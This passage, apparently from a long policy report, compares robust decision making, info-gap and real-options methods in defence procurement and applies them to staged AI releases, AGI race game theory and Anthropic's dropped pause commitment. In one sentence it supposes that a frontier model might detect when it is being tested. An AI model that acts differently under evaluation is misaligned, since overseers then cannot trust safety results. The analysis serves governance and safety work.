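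Planners also can't assume that the sea will keep rising slowly. The projections reported by Xinhua include a "reasonable worst-case scenario" in which ice sheets become unstable and the sea around Britain rises more than 15 metres by 2300. Planners would learn little about that possibility from measuring rises of two centimetres at a time.

### How robust decision making works

In robust decision making, analysts use computers to test plans against such possibilities. Robert Lempert of RAND, a research organisation, developed the method with colleagues in the 2000s. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions".

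Analysts start by agreeing with the decision-makers on the goals, the available plans and the uncertain quantities. They simulate each plan in hundreds to many thousands of futures, then use a search program to look for conditions that the failures have in common. They change the plan to deal with those conditions and simulate it again. They leave probabilities until the end, when they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for a different plan to be better.

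As a small example, suppose the developer in the invented release decision doesn't know how much harm the model would do per period at full exposure, or what share of users it takes to reveal a fault. The developer tries harms of 0, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000, and detection points of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, which combine into 20 futures. A plan passes if its total over the two periods is no worse than −150.

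If the developer releases to everyone and withdraws the model when a fault appears, it passes only in the four futures with no harm. If it starts with a tenth of users and expands to everyone unless it finds a fault, it passes in ten. In eight of the ten futures where it fails, a tenth of users is too few to reveal the fault, so the developer expands a faulty model.

The developer can now repair the plan by expanding to a fifth of users, instead of to everyone, if it finds no fault among the first tenth. The revised plan passes in 12 futures, but a sound model then brings a total benefit of 30 rather than 110. The developer may prefer to look for a test that reveals the fault some other way, and it now knows what the test has to detect.

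The totals of four, ten and 12 are less informative than they appear, because adding 20 more harmless futures would raise every plan's score by 20. Mogensen and Thorstad's worry about counting futures applies here. The description of the failures is more useful, and adding harmless futures would not change it.

For an info-gap analysis of the same plan, suppose the developer's best estimate is that exposing 8% of users would reveal a fault that does harm of 1,000. The staged plan works until the true figure exceeds 10%, so the true figure can be up to a quarter higher than the estimate. An info-gap analysis is quicker to calculate and easier to report, but it doesn't cover what happens beyond the first failure.

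### Comparing info-gap with its rivals

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) compares info-gap with robust decision making on a more realistic problem, choosing between paths for greenhouse gas emissions. In the study, the climate could change abruptly if it crossed a threshold. Nobody knew where the threshold was, but policymakers could learn about it over time. That is closer to the situation with frontier AI than a parking garage is.

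Robust decision making and info-gap analysis led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues attributed the differences to the order of the analysis, how each method treats gains and losses, and how each uses imprecise information about probabilities. Users of robust decision making often measure regret, so a plan can score badly because it missed a large gain, whereas info-gap users assess such gains separately. A regulator worried about catastrophe and a company worried about falling behind could reasonably want to score plans differently.

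Matrosov, Woods and Harou (2013) applied the same two methods to water supply in the Thames basin, where planners had to choose among packages of new infrastructure and measures to reduce demand. They found the methods complementary. Info-gap graphs compare how quickly the packages' performance declines as conditions move away from the estimate, while robust decision making identifies the combinations of conditions that cause a package to fail.

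Roach and colleagues (2016) found a larger difference, though they compared info-gap with robust optimisation, in which a program generates its own plans and tests them over the whole range of futures. In their case study, which resembled a water supply zone in Sussex, in southern England, robust optimisation found cheaper plans for every level of robustness they considered. One reason is that info-gap can rule out a plan that fails near the estimate even if it works almost everywhere else, which would have raised costs in this case. Sniedovich had objected to this feature on theoretical grounds. Part of the cost difference may also have arisen because the info-gap analysis could choose only from a list of plans prepared in advance.

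These studies can't establish which method leads to better results in practice, because nobody built the plans and observed how they performed. No water company or flood authority appears to have built anything based on an info-gap result. Robust decision making has had more practical use. For example, the US Bureau of Reclamation used it in a 2012 study of future water shortages in the Colorado River basin to identify the conditions in which the existing system would fail. This is evidence that a public agency found the method useful for planning, but it can take decades to find out how well a plan works.

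## How these methods have fared in defence

Armed forces, like flood planners, buy flexibility because their equipment lasts for decades and nobody knows what it will have to do. A war can test that equipment within a few years of delivery, so there is better evidence in defence than in infrastructure on whether an option worked when it was needed.

### The Littoral Combat Ship

The US Navy designed the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters, around a real option. Each ship would carry one of three packages of equipment, for clearing mines, hunting submarines or fighting small boats. The Navy would change the package when the mission changed, so it wouldn't have to predict which threat would matter most. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) that the Navy planned to invest more than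 $25 billion in the ships through 2035.

The Navy planned for less switching than the idea of interchangeable packages suggested. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2013) gives the planned totals as 52 ships and 64 packages, which would leave only 12 packages spare if every ship always carried one. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)/Frigate Program* (2017) reports that under the Navy's plans at the time, a given ship might rarely or never change its package. The Navy was still paying for the ability to switch packages, though it no longer expected many ships to use it.

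The packages also arrived late, and the submarine-hunting package never arrived. In 2022 the Navy moved to cancel it, including its main sonar, and planned to use new frigates with a different sonar instead. The Navy then argued that it needed fewer Littoral Combat Ships and proposed retiring nine of them early (Eckstein, 2022, *Navy effort to cancel LCS mission package triggers new cost breach*). One ship, the Sioux City, left service in 2023 after less than five years.

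A modular design makes it possible to drop one package without scrapping every ship, so in a sense the option worked. But the Navy had bought the ships before it knew whether the equipment would work. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) found that the fleet had not demonstrated the abilities it needed for its mission. Testing had raised doubts about whether the ships could defend themselves, and essential equipment kept failing, which makes the ships a poor platform for any package.

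### Mines in the Strait of Hormuz

The mine-clearing package got its test in 2026. *Strait of Hormuz Under Threat of Mines* (Forecast International, 2026) reports that the Navy retired its four old minesweepers in Bahrain in September 2025 and replaced them with Littoral Combat Ships. Only one of the two ship designs uses the mine package, and three ships had received it.

In March 2026, the Pentagon's testing office reported that the Navy had supplied too little data to judge whether the replacement package was effective, according to Military Times' *The US has counter mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026). An earlier report had found that the system for sweeping mines with an unmanned boat was available only 29% of the time. If each of the three ships carried one such system and the systems broke down independently, there would be about a 36% chance at any moment that none of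 them worked.

Several parts had no backup. Naval News' *Unproven Littoral Combat Ships are replacing retired MCM ships in Bahrain* explains that the ship can't launch its unmanned boats if the frame that lowers them into the water breaks. Crews often couldn't make repairs without help from the manufacturer. An analyst told Military Times that preparing for a mission took nearly six hours even when everything worked.

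War with Iran began in late February 2026, and Iran laid mines in the strait that spring. The Maritime Executive's *As Iran Lays Mines, Two Gulf-Based Minesweepers Were Moved to Malaysia* (2026) reported that two of the three ships were on their way to Malaysia, 3,000 nautical miles away, in mid-March. There may have been good reasons to move them, but they were unavailable to clear mines when the mining started.

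The Navy's chief, Admiral Daryl Caudle, defended the ships' equipment against the critics in Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is ‘a very good package’* (2026). A retired minesweeper commander told Military Times that people had once doubted the old minesweepers too, and that crews had proved them wrong. In late August the US military announced that it had cleared the main routes through the strait, more than four months after clearing began. *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the admiral in charge credited a force led by divers and Navy SEALs, along with aircraft from several services. It is unclear what the Littoral Combat Ships contributed, so the episode doesn't prove that their equipment failed.

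The Navy's worst decision was probably to retire the minesweepers in Bahrain before it had evidence that their replacement worked. This committed it to the less tested method, although it still had four minesweepers in Japan.

### Denmark's StanFlex

Denmark had used interchangeable modules for decades. In the 1980s, the Danish navy needed to replace 22 warships of three classes but could not afford 22 new ones, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The navy instead planned 16 modular ships, later cut to 14, and called the system StanFlex. Each ship had slots for four modules, which could hold anything from anti-ship missiles to equipment for laying mines or surveying the seabed.

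According to an Atlantic Council commentary, the American trouble came from how the US Navy carried out the idea, not from the idea itself. That seems right, and the two programmes differed in ways that could explain the results. Denmark standardised the slot, then filled it largely with kinds of equipment navies already knew how to use. The US Navy was developing unmanned mine-clearing systems while building the ships that depended on them, so a delay in the equipment left ships without a mission. It also built two different ship designs.

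Distance also mattered. The Danish ships were meant for the Baltic, which is nowhere more than 120 miles wide, so a ship that needed another module was never far from a port. A Littoral Combat Ship in the Gulf might be thousands of miles from its spare package and the people who could install it.

The 14 Danish ships that first carried StanFlex modules have retired, but Defense Media Network's *Absalon Class Littoral Support Ships* reports that a later, larger class uses the same containers. Denmark therefore benefited from its spending on the modules even if a particular ship seldom changed them. But it never fought the Baltic war for which it designed the original ships, so StanFlex has faced no test like the one in Hormuz.

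### Building before the tests are finished

A buyer can also stay flexible by purchasing a few units, testing them and only then ordering more. The Pentagon instead ordered many of its F-35 fighters before it had finished testing the aircraft. It ordered the first production aircraft in 2007, a few months after the first test flight. By the time it approved full-rate production in March 2024, the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of procurement, called the early start to production "acquisition malpractice" in 2012.

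When a manufacturer builds during testing, every fault that testers find has to be fixed in the aircraft already delivered:

retrofit cost = aircraft built per year × years until the fault is found × cost of each repair

If a fault takes three years to find and $5 million per aircraft to fix, building 50 aircraft a year results in a $750 million repair bill. Halving the production rate halves that bill, however likely the fault was, so a low production rate works like an exposure limit. In 2013, the official estimate for retrofitting the first ten batches of F-35s was about $1.7 billion.

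The retrofit bill is less than half a percent of the roughly $400 billion the Pentagon expected to spend on acquiring the aircraft, which might be a reasonable price for getting fighters sooner. The larger loss was that cancelling the programme became very hard to imagine, because it had suppliers across the country and several allied air forces were waiting for deliveries. This also left the Pentagon with less power to bargain over repairs.

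In 2003 the Pentagon made "evolutionary acquisition", or buying in stages, its official preferred strategy. It would field a useful first version of a weapon and define later versions as the technology matured and users reported back. Missile defence became a prominent example. President George W. Bush ordered in December 2002 that a first set of interceptors be ready by 2004, and the agency in charge was exempt from many of the usual acquisition rules.

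The US Missile Defense Agency put interceptors in silos before it had finished testing them. In 2008 it began fielding a second version of the part that strikes the incoming warhead. That version failed both of its intercept tests in 2010 and didn't succeed until 2014, when the agency already had several on alert. Evolutionary acquisition was supposed to let each stage inform the next, but because the fielding date was fixed, the next stage began whether or not test results were available.

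Supporters could fairly answer that a doubtful interceptor is better than none if a missile is on its way, because one that misses leaves the country about as badly off as it would have been without it (unless leaders take more risks because they trust it). The argument doesn't carry over to a faulty frontier model, which can do harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

### Three guidance systems for the Javelin

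The Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, is a better example of testing before commitment. In August 1986 the US Army paid three teams $30 million each to develop competing ways to guide it. The first required the soldier to keep a laser pointed at the target until the missile hit. The second required the soldier to steer the missile by signals sent through a long optical fibre, while watching the view from the missile's nose. The third used an infrared seeker that guided the missile automatically, so the soldier could fire and take cover.

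In *Real Options in Military System Acquisition*, Angelis, Ford and Dillard (2013) retrospectively calculated what the three contracts were worth as options. They scored each system on criteria such as lethality, weight and the soldier's safety, and assigned each a chance of success.

| Guidance | Effectiveness, out of 10 | Programme cost ($ million) | Assumed chance of success | Calculated option value ($ million) |
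|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 5.69 | 180 | 60% | 92 |
| Optical fibre | 5.88 | 220 | 50% | 145 |
| Infrared | 6.79 | 300 | 40% | 234 |

On these figures, the laser had the highest expected effectiveness and the lowest cost. If the Army preferred the laser, it should have paid at most $92 million for the three contracts together, and it paid $90 million. Angelis and colleagues recommend dividing the money according to risk, with about $25 million for the laser, $30 million for the fibre and $37 million for the infrared seeker.

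The close match between $90 million and $92 million is much less impressive than it looks. Angelis and colleagues call their weights and probabilities "notional", and they chose them 27 years after the Army signed the contracts. One of them, Dillard, had helped manage the Javelin's development. Their formula is also odd. It comes down to

option value = chance of failure × (programme cost + cost of fixing the failure)

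which for the laser is 0.4 × (180 + 50), or 92. The more likely a technology is to fail, the more the option is worth. An infrared seeker that was certain to fail would have the highest value of all, at $390 million. The formula counts the money the Army saves by walking away, but leaves out the value of the missile it would then not have.

A simpler calculation makes a better case for the competition. If the three efforts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 88%, compared with 60% for the laser alone. The Army's extra $60 million therefore raised its chance of getting a working missile by 28 percentage points. This calculation still depends on the notional probabilities, but it does count the missile as a benefit.

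After 27 months, all three teams had hit their targets more than 60% of the time, so the tests eliminated no one. The laser did best in the Army's cost analysis, but the selection board picked the infrared seeker because soldiers could fire it and hide. The board might well have made the same choice if the Army hadn't paid for the other two.

The successful tests also made the programme look safer than it was. The programme office knew several parts were still immature, but the Secretary of Defense's office accepted the risk, partly because the Army had spent 27 months comparing technologies. Full-scale development grew from a planned 36 months and $298 million to 54 months and $443 million.

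By 2013, US forces had fired more than 1,000 Javelins in Iraq and Afghanistan, with close to 98% reliability. In hindsight, the Army ended up with a good missile, and the trials didn't remove the main technical risk. Nobody finished developing the laser, so we can't tell whether it would have been worse. We also can't tell whether a 40% chance of success was the right estimate in 1986. The study has the same selection bias as the Lisbon bridge example, because it is about a weapon that worked.

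### Production lines that nobody kept running

The Javelin later became an example of how an option can decay. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US government wanted to increase production of several weapons quickly. In theory it had that option, because the factories existed. *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production* (Loidolt, 2026) compares what happened.

Production of the Stinger anti-aircraft missile stalled. The Army hadn't bought one in 18 years, skilled workers were scarce and some parts were obsolete. Javelin production stalled too, after years of orders just large enough to keep the programme going. Production of guided rockets, by contrast, rose by 40% between 2022 and 2024. The Army had kept buying them in large numbers before the war, and the programme had stocked up on circuit chips that might become hard to get. Steady demand for the Patriot interceptor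 had led industry to start building a new factory in 2019, which opened in late 2022, when Ukraine urgently needed interceptors.

All of these weapons received emergency money and attention after the invasion, so Loidolt attributes the differences to earlier decisions. This is one analyst's reading of a handful of programmes, and some of the missiles are harder to build than others. But the explanation is plausible, and it fits Loidolt's point that munitions often serve as "bill payers" for other priorities in peacetime budgets.

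Suppose it costs $20 million a year to keep a production line ready. Over 18 years of peace that adds up to $360 million, and every year an official looking for savings will see a cost with no visible benefit. If the official cuts it, nothing goes wrong until a war starts, when somebody else will probably be in charge. The option can also disappear gradually, without anyone deciding to give it up, as workers retire and suppliers close.

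Loidolt recommends funding some production lines continuously, writing the right to faster deliveries into contracts, and rehearsing a surge by producing something at the higher rate. A rehearsal can reveal that a supplier has gone out of business, which a plan on paper can't. A developer's ability to withdraw a model needs to be rehearsed too. If no one has tried switching customers back to an older model in the past year, the developer doesn't know whether it still can.

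### Choosing weapons without agreeing on the next war

The number of each weapon a country should buy depends on which wars it will fight, and nobody can assign defensible probabilities to those wars. Loeb (2005), in a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, found that the Pentagon predicted its demand for precision-guided munitions from a few specific scenarios. A stockpile that suits those scenarios may be badly suited to any other war.

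In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) applied robust decision making to the choice of air-launched weapons. They built a fast model that assigns these weapons to targets and ran it through many thousands of possible futures, each a 20-year series of military campaigns. They found a mix of weapons that met its goals across a wide range of those futures.

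The more useful finding was that a strategy's performance depended on the rule for replacing weapons after each campaign as well as on the mix of weapons. Suppose an air force starts with 1,000 long-range missiles and fires 700 of them. If it buys 100 a year, it will have 600 when the next campaign begins three years later, and if it buys 200 a year, it will have 900. If that campaign also needs 700 missiles, only the second plan works, even though both started with the same stock. Loidolt's evidence adds a complication, because a rule that calls for 200 a year can't be followed if the factory can make only 100.

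Lempert and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. RAND's *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) later recommended robust decision making for planning the US Air Force's future capabilities. A recommendation from RAND, which the Air Force funds, is a step towards adoption, but it doesn't show that the Air Force has bought different weapons because of it.

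Info-gap theory has had even less effect on defence. In *Inspections to Avert Terrorism* (2005), the economists Moffitt, Stranlund and Field used it to ask how many shipping containers a port should inspect for a terrorist weapon when nobody knows the chance of an attack. Inspecting more containers always raises the chance of finding the weapon, but the economists showed that it doesn't always make the decision more robust, because inspections also cost money.

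As an invented example, suppose a port can accept expected costs of up to 100, and a weapon that gets through would cost 10,000. Inspecting a share s of the containers costs 160s², since queues grow as inspectors stop more traffic. With no inspections, the port stays within its limit if the chance of a weapon is at most 1%. If it inspects half the containers, it can tolerate a chance of 1.2%. If it inspects 70%, the tolerable chance falls to about 0.7%, because inspections have used up most of the budget. A developer that keeps adding review to every release could run into the same problem.

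Yoffe and Ben-Haim (2006) took a similar approach to bioterrorism in *An Info-Gap Approach to Policy Selection for Bio-Terror Response*. They compared public health responses by how wrong the assumptions about an outbreak could be before illness exceeded an acceptable level. Both papers are academic demonstrations, and neither appears to have led a port or defence authority to change its procedures.

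### Warnings and voting rules

In *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence*, Ben-Haim (2018) also applies the theory to intelligence, arguing that analysts should ask how much of what they believe could be wrong before their conclusion would change. In early 1968, American analysts had plenty of evidence that communist forces in Vietnam were preparing for something. They discounted the possibility of a major attack during the Tet holiday because they thought the holiday was sacred to the Vietnamese. Changing that one belief would have changed the meaning of nearly all the other evidence.

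Ben-Haim admits that hindsight helps here, because analysts hold hundreds of beliefs and it is much easier to pick out the decisive one after the attack. But asking the question takes little effort, and it would suit a company whose case for releasing a model rests on one claim, such as that the model can't detect when it is being tested.

Another of Ben-Haim's examples applies directly to triggers. Suppose commanders use five yes-or-no questions to decide whether a counterinsurgency strategy is failing. If they change course only when all five answers point to failure, a single wrong answer is enough to keep a failing strategy in place. If they require only four, they can still change course when one answer is wrong.

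However, if the strategy is working, the unanimous rule still gives the right result with four wrong answers, while the four-out-of-five rule does so with no more than three. Which rule is better depends on whether it is worse to abandon a good strategy or to continue a bad one. Where continuing could be catastrophic, as with a dangerous AI model, a trigger that requires every indicator to agree is probably a mistake.

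### Who controls the trigger

In these programmes, the organisation that had to act on a trigger often stood to lose by acting. The Navy wanted the mine package in service and also decided when to declare it ready, which it did in 2023. The Pentagon's testing office could criticise the decision but relied on the Navy for data. The Navy ran no further operational tests of the package in the 2025 fiscal year, so the office's assessment remained "unable to determine", but the old minesweepers were retired anyway.

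Auditors at GAO, who can publish findings but can't stop the Navy from using a ship, had tried to change this. In 2022 GAO recommended that the Navy tie its decisions about using the ships to its progress in fixing them, which would have given the Navy a reason to fix them first. Years earlier, GAO had told a congressional committee that the Pentagon sometimes agreed with its recommendations on the ships but had done little to carry them out.

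A badly designed trigger can even penalise the right decision. Under the Nunn–McCurdy law, the Pentagon must notify Congress when a weapons programme's unit cost rises too far above its original estimate. The Javelin triggered a notification when its development overran, which is the kind of problem the law is meant to expose. But the Navy also triggered one in 2022 by cancelling the submarine-hunting package. Defense Daily's *Navy Informs Congress Of Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breach* reports that the cancellation pushed the unit cost of the remaining modules at least 30% above the original baseline.

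Part of this is presumably the effect of spreading a fixed development cost over fewer units. If a programme spends 300 on development and buys 30 modules, each carries 10 of that cost. If it cancels ten after spending the money, the other 20 carry 15 each, even though total spending hasn't risen. An official who wanted to avoid a notice to Congress would therefore have had a reason to keep buying equipment that didn't work.

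AI developers could create the same incentive if they judged a safety team by how many launches it delayed, or reported every withdrawn model as a failure. They would do better to let people whose budgets and careers don't depend on the launch collect their own evidence and decide whether to stop it.

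## Whether waiting keeps its value in a race

The US Army could spend 27 months comparing three guidance systems for the Javelin because all three would still be available at the end. Option value, the benefit of deciding later with more information, depends on the opportunity still being there. A frontier developer may lose it to a competitor while waiting. A developer that limits its own release may also fail to reduce the public's exposure, because people who can't get its model can use someone else's.

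In the invented case, starting with a tenth of users was better than full release whenever the chance of a fault, p, was above 10%. That assumed the other nine-tenths would still be available in period two. If a rival signs them up and keeps them, the value of starting small falls from 110 − 200p to 20 − 110p for the developer, which then does better with full release unless p is above about 18%. If the rival's model is just as likely to be faulty, the public also faces the same expected harm as if the cautious developer had released to everyone.

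### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies an extreme version of this problem. Two players, such as the United States and China, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. The leader deploys first, pays the cost and takes most of the value. If the AGI turns out to be misaligned, both players suffer the same catastrophe. Their expected payoffs are

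leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of a safe AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, D is the harm a catastrophe does to each player, I is the cost of deploying and S is the follower's share of the value.

A player who expects the other to deploy will try to go first once leading has a higher payoff than following, which happens when V is above I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π). The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this threshold, because the catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs and cancels.

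Suppose deployment costs 80, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each player 1,000 and the follower gets nothing. Leading beats following once the AGI is worth more than 100. But the leader expects a net gain only if the AGI is worth more than 350, because the gain must also cover its expected loss of 200 from a catastrophe. Tan calls the range from 100 to 350 the "suicide region". A player in that range expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more by coming second.

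If each player would lose 2,000 in the catastrophe, the region runs from 100 to 600. The race starts no earlier than before, but deploying is a losing bet at more of the values where players would still do it. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", wouldn't slow the race by itself, because it would mainly raise people's estimates of D.

A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's only 75%, coming second adds 50 to the harm it expects, so it will deploy when its AGI is worth 37.5 rather than 100. If the harm from a catastrophe were 2,000, it would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". This result is uncomfortable for any company that justifies building dangerous technology by saying that others would build it less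 carefully.

The thresholds come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, although Tan presents the analysis as real-options theory. Tan leaves the value of waiting to future research. The model therefore shows how competition could stop players from using their option to wait, but not how much that option was worth.

### Liability and prize sharing

Tan's first remedy is to make the leader liable for a penalty that the follower doesn't share, so that the leader's loss no longer cancels out. In the example, a penalty of 1,000 for an unsafe AGI raises the trigger from 100 to 350, the leader's original break-even point. Society should wait until the AGI is worth 600, because the catastrophe would hurt both players. Raising the trigger to 600 takes a penalty of 2,000, or 2D, the level at which Tan says the suicide region closes.

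Nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin as collateral, as Tan acknowledges, so the rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive. A smaller penalty would still raise the trigger somewhat. Tan also wants the leader to post the money in advance and to forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows, but the formula for 2D assumes that the leader pays only if the AGI is unsafe. If the forfeit were certain, 400 would be enough in the example. But a leader with a certificate would pay nothing, so the protection would depend on how well the certifier could judge an AGI's safety.

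The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received about 42% of the value, the trigger would rise to 600 and the region would close. Tan suggests doing this through a windfall clause, a treaty under which the winner passes on part of its gains. If the follower received half, neither player would gain by going first, since the follower would get the same share without paying for deployment. Tan accepts the risk of too much delay because the loss from delay is finite.

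Enforcing the treaty is a harder problem. Tan expects the winner to dominate the loser militarily and economically. That dominance is why the treaty is needed, but it also makes the treaty less credible, because a country with that much power could stop sharing.

### Whether the winner takes everything

These results depend heavily on the follower getting almost nothing. If the follower kept 30% of the value, the trigger in the example would rise from 100 to 250. For the frontier models that companies sell today, the follower's share is well above zero. A company that releases its model a few months late can still win customers and use distillation to copy some of what the leader's model does.

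Tan also assumes that a catastrophe harms both players equally. That fits a global disaster, but when a faulty product harms only its own users, its developer faces most of the lawsuits and lost customers. Those costs don't cancel out between competitors, so they do deter the developer from taking the risk. Tan's model is therefore much better evidence about a contest for world dominance than about whether a company can release its next AI system in stages without losing too much.

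The belief that the winner takes everything could cause a race even if it is wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI, and those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry to argue against an all-out race and for greater resilience. A country confident that it could withstand coming second would have less reason to deploy early.

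### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, less than half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c from the extra danger.

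Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains on average by rushing while the other doesn't. If c is larger, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 20% and c is 40. The gain from rushing is 24, which is less than the cost, and a country's expected payoffs are:

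| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 60 | −4 |
| Accelerate | 44 | 20 |

If both countries hold back, neither wants to change, but the same is true if both are racing, so the danger makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize verification, since a country that can't tell what its rival is doing tends to assume the worst. They also extend the model to many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. In that version, restraint is easier to maintain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development brings greater benefits in the meantime than rushing.

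Tan replies that this describes countries deciding whether to start a race, but the real race is already under way and each player takes the other's acceleration for granted. That may be a fair description of the present, but it narrows the claim that the prospect of catastrophe can't deter players. In Tan's example with an AGI worth 200, the leader expects to lose 120 and the follower 200, but neither loses anything if neither deploys. A player sure that the other would wait would also wait. In both models, fear of the rival can keep a race going however large the catastrophe is, and players who trust each other can avoid a race if the catastrophe is large enough.

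Besides trusting each other, the two countries have to agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both see the same risk. If one believes that c is 40 and the other believes it is 10, the second will race, and the first then does better by racing too. A single sceptical country can therefore end the restraint, so disagreement over probabilities matters again. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. In its single-round model of the United States and China, cooperation produces the most growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage.

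### Cooperation games with a hidden threshold

Laboratory experiments give some idea of when people manage to hold back together. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost a further sum, the "catastrophe". Players first proposed a non-binding group target and made non-binding individual pledges. They then bought their chips without seeing the others' purchases.

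| Chips the group needed | Loss per player if it fell short | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

In the games with a range, a spinning wheel picked the exact figure after everyone had bought their chips. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold destroyed it. This did not show in the players' pledges, which were slightly higher when the threshold was uncertain, at about 16 chips each. Those players then bought only about eight. When the threshold was known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged.

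The players had good reason to behave this way. If a group needs exactly 150 chips and the others have bought 135, the last player can spend €6 on 15 chips and save €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1.

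By the same arithmetic, cooperation should survive on these payoffs if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this with 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When it was between 140 and 160, all ten groups failed.

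Other studies mostly support the main result. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and groups did particularly badly when they didn't know even the probabilities of the possible thresholds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some studies find no significant difference between known and unknown probabilities. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews evidence that people cooperate even less when there is no threshold than when the threshold is uncertain.

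### Whether a plain limit would be easier to agree

AI developers are in much the same position as the groups facing a range. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to make catastrophe likely, and the written capability thresholds are guesses. Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" in biology was wide enough that a long laboratory trial didn't resolve it. If the games are a guide, companies in this position will promise more than they deliver, even if they all want to avoid the catastrophe. Better tests might not help much unless they narrow the range a great deal, since halving a wide range can still leave it too wide.

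This experiment is only an analogy for a race between AI companies. Students played once for a few euros, with equal resources, and the size of the loss varied by no more than a factor of two. Cooperation should be easier for companies because they deal with each other repeatedly and can observe some of what their competitors do, but harder because they stand to earn billions by breaking an agreement.

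A fixed limit on exposure, such as a maximum number of users or running copies, would remove arguments about whether a model had crossed a threshold, but it wouldn't by itself remove the incentive to cheat. The groups in the experiment could also have chosen a fixed number, because 200 chips guaranteed safety. About a third of the players proposed 200, and their groups still failed.

A plain number is useful because others can attach a penalty to it. Suppose nine players have bought 20 chips each and the tenth is tempted to buy only the ten cheap ones. Stopping there saves €10 and costs about €2 in lost returns and added risk, so a fine of more than €8 would remove the temptation. The fine works even if nobody knows where the real threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend something similar for climate policy. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with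 countries that stayed out, so joining was worthwhile once enough others had joined.

A plain limit is therefore likely to be easier to enforce than an ambiguous capability threshold, but it may be no easier to negotiate. A cap on the number of users would restrict the largest company the most, and the companies would still disagree about how strict the cap should be.

### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

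Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, citing the race between developers. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

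Anthropic kept some narrower promises for highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It concedes that it often won't know enough to tell whether either condition holds.

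Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Both the old and new policies therefore depend on what competitors do. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors did less, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

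That difference matters in a game with two stable outcomes. Two companies following the old rule would start out careful and have no reason to stop, but under the new rule each could wait indefinitely for the other to be careful first, even though both would be willing to match.

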